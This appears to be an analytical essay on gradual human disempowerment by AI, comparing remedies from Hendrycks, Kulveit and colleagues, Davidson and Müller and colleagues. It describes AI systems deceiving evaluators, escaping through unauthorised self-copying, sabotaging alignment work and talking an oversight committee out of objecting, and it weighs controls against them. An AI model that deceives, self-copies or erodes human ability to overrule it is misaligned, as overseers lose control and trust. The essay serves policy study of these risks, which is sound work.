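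Humans can't currently confirm that an AI system is aligned. *Common Ground* reports a shared expectation that AI systems on the current path will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. Punishing bad behaviour may only hide it. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people often behave well when they expect punishment but keep their inclinations and pass them on. Allocating computing power by objective criteria, as Harris suggests, would at least stop rewarding AI systems for deceiving human judges.

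Lasting values can be a problem too. Hendrycks points out that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have reflected the prejudices of its time. AI that lets people correct its values would be safer, but whoever took control of its training could then change those values for the worse.

Citizens could also have AI representatives to argue for their interests in politics, as both Davidson and Kulveit et al. suggest. These might keep up with competition that people can't follow. Suppose each citizen's representative has $1 of computing power a day, and a company's lobbying agent has $10,000. A million citizens who pooled their representatives would have 100 times as much computing power as the company. They would lose this advantage if one supplier provided all the representatives and could bias them with a single update.

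People could have AI systems enforce agreements that humans might break. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, gives the example of the United States and China promising to respect each other's sovereignty permanently. Neither can trust the other's future leaders, but both might trust suitably trained AI. Such an agreement could outlast human power, but only because people would have given AI systems enough power to betray them. The draft calls giving AI systems that much power "trust handoff" and predicts that most powerful actors will do it too early.

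### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks recommends more safety research, no rights for AI systems for several decades, and unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries to remove competitive pressure. He opposes granting rights sooner because that would limit people's ability to decide which AI systems spread, but Salib and Goldstein think property rights could make AI less dangerous. Cooperation would weaken selection for selfish agents the most, but it is the hardest to achieve because each country gains if it races while the others hold back.

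He also suggests helping AI systems form a "Leviathan", an alliance that would restrain any member trying to seize power. The name is Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Such an alliance could act much faster than human police, but it would work only if no AI system were stronger than all the others combined, and its members might unite against people.

Hendrycks wants AI systems to need people. His model is a coral reef, where the coral shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they produce. The algae need what the coral provides, but advanced AI may need nothing from people, so developers could artificially make it depend on human wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks AI systems might eventually evolve a way around this dependence, so he recommends it mainly for the short term.

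### Kulveit and colleagues' remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and studying how to align whole societies rather than single AI systems. The limits include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster democratic procedures and a requirement that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs.

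They describe the limits as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. Suppose a rule requiring people to approve a firm's decisions costs the firm $1 million a year, and the fine for skipping approval is $10 million. The fine deters the firm if inspectors catch at least one violation in ten. If better AI raises the cost of waiting for approval to $20 million, the fine doesn't deter the firm even if inspectors catch every violation. Lawmakers could set fines as a multiple of what the firm gains, but they would first have to find out the amount.

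If some countries give up economic growth to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider international coordination essential. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Müller and colleagues' remedies

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control how AI systems reproduce. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say this control must be centralized, held by humans, and "absolute and complete". The abstract in The Living Library adds that regulators should treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception gives models no advantage.

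Rana and Singh turn this into rules that an auditor could check. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memory and tools. No agent could rent cloud servers by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

*Robot Evolution* (2021) suggests that robots that evolve should be built only in a reproduction centre, which would limit how many it made each day, test them before release, and have a switch to stop production. But an AI model is a file, so anyone with access and enough storage can copy it without a factory.

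Control is difficult mainly because it has to be nearly perfect. If each attempt at unauthorised copying has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one escape. To keep that chance below 1%, controls must stop all but about one attempt in a million. One escape needn't be a disaster, because the escaped system still has to find computing power, and people may be able to shut it down. But tightening the rules afterwards won't undo the escape unless people find every copy.

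### The danger of central control

A central authority that decided which AI systems could reproduce would itself have enormous power. It could refuse to copy models that criticised the government, or license only those sold by a favoured company. For complete control, it would also have to stop people from freely downloading and modifying models, which would make people more dependent on approved suppliers. Hendrycks warns that a regime that controlled advanced AI could build its own values into the technology and use surveillance to stay in power. Central control could therefore prevent AI agents from winning power but still let a few people take it from everyone else.

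Dividing the authority would help. Suppose five independent bodies hold keys, and three must agree before anyone can copy a powerful system. If each body has a 10% chance of falling under one faction's control, the faction has about a 0.9% chance of controlling at least three, compared with 10% for a single body. But the bodies wouldn't be independent if one government appointed all their members, or if they all relied on the same AI model for advice. The mutual inspections in *Introducing Plan A* divide power in another way, since neither country has to trust the other to police itself.

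### Can people wait until problems appear?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that work on gradual disempowerment can largely wait. People must prepare for a sudden AI takeover or coup before the danger is obvious, because by then it may be too late to respond. A gradual loss of influence would give them time to understand the problem and use powerful AI to help solve it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everybody were losing badly.

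Davidson also doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. He thinks they might either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to prevent it, perhaps by sabotaging the work. If they were that misaligned, waiting for their help would be dangerous.

Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that gradual change could damage the institutions people would use to respond to it, and cause harms that people fail to recognise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have given up authority.

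Governments could also lose their reasons to act. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must start taxing AI use before they stop depending on workers. It supports this with the false claim that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea still supports the broader argument that governments serve people who have some power over them.

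The dispute partly depends on whether people can respond before they lose the ability to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose 8% of their capacity each year, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. Suppose a government needs half its current capacity to pass and enforce a major AI law. The table shows how long it can wait before starting if the law takes three years, and if AI help cuts this to six months.

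| Capacity lost per year | Years until half is left | Latest start for a three-year law | Latest start for a six-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.8 | year 19.8 | year 22.3 |
| 8% | 8.3 | year 5.3 | year 7.8 |
| 15% | 4.3 | year 1.3 | year 3.8 |

Davidson's case for waiting is good if capacity falls slowly, and AI help makes a large difference if capacity falls fast. But *Policy myopia* bases its rates of decline on research into outsourcing and the loss of skills and institutional memory, which may be a poor guide to how fast governments lose capacity. People may also take years to notice the problem, which would leave less time to act before the deadline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

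Some measures can wait much longer than others. A government can raise a tax on AI companies later, as long as it can still collect the tax. But a register of who owns and runs those companies is most useful before agents have much to hide. The technology to monitor data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to develop, and limits on self-copying have to be in place before any agent escapes.

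Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle clearly supports cheap preparations such as registers and monitoring technology. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, it is less clear that it supports central control over all AI reproduction, which could itself do serious and irreversible damage.

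### Signs that would show who is right

If AI agents held assets that humans couldn't take back, that would be evidence against waiting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, but a company can let its agent spend freely and still have the power to take the money back. A better test would be for regulators to ask the owners of AI-run companies to withdraw a tenth of their money within a month. Regulators could then count how many failed, and check whether an agent had blocked the withdrawal or the money was tied up in buildings.

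Decisions that no human can reverse would be a more serious sign. *Types of handoff to AIs* describes a fictional committee that formally controls an army of superintelligent AI systems. Each time the committee objected, the AI patiently explained why the committee was wrong, so it no longer objects when the AI negotiates a treaty with China. No one can tell from the committee's record whether it could still overrule the AI. Governments and companies could test whether they can still overrule their own AI systems by occasionally ordering a reversal as a drill, for example by having people run a power grid without AI for a day.

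*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so a failed drill wouldn't prove that they had lost power permanently. Davidson's view would look better if people could retrain staff and pass the drill a year later than if they failed more drills each year despite trying.

Failed enforcement would be another warning sign, such as a company ignoring a court order or a government withdrawing a rule because an AI supplier threatens to cut off essential services. Companies defied regulators long before AI, so the trend matters more than any single case. Even a fall in failures could be a bad sign, because regulators who expect to lose may stop bringing cases.

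Davidson's prediction that AI will help people respond is also testable. Researchers could record how long governments take to fix each serious problem after someone reports it. That time should fall if AI helps as much as he hopes. If it instead rises while people lose control of more decisions, waiting becomes harder to defend.

The evidence so far mostly supports Davidson. The owners of Andon Market can still overrule Luna, and AI companies publish the reports that state laws require. A US order to stop a major training run would be a much harder test.
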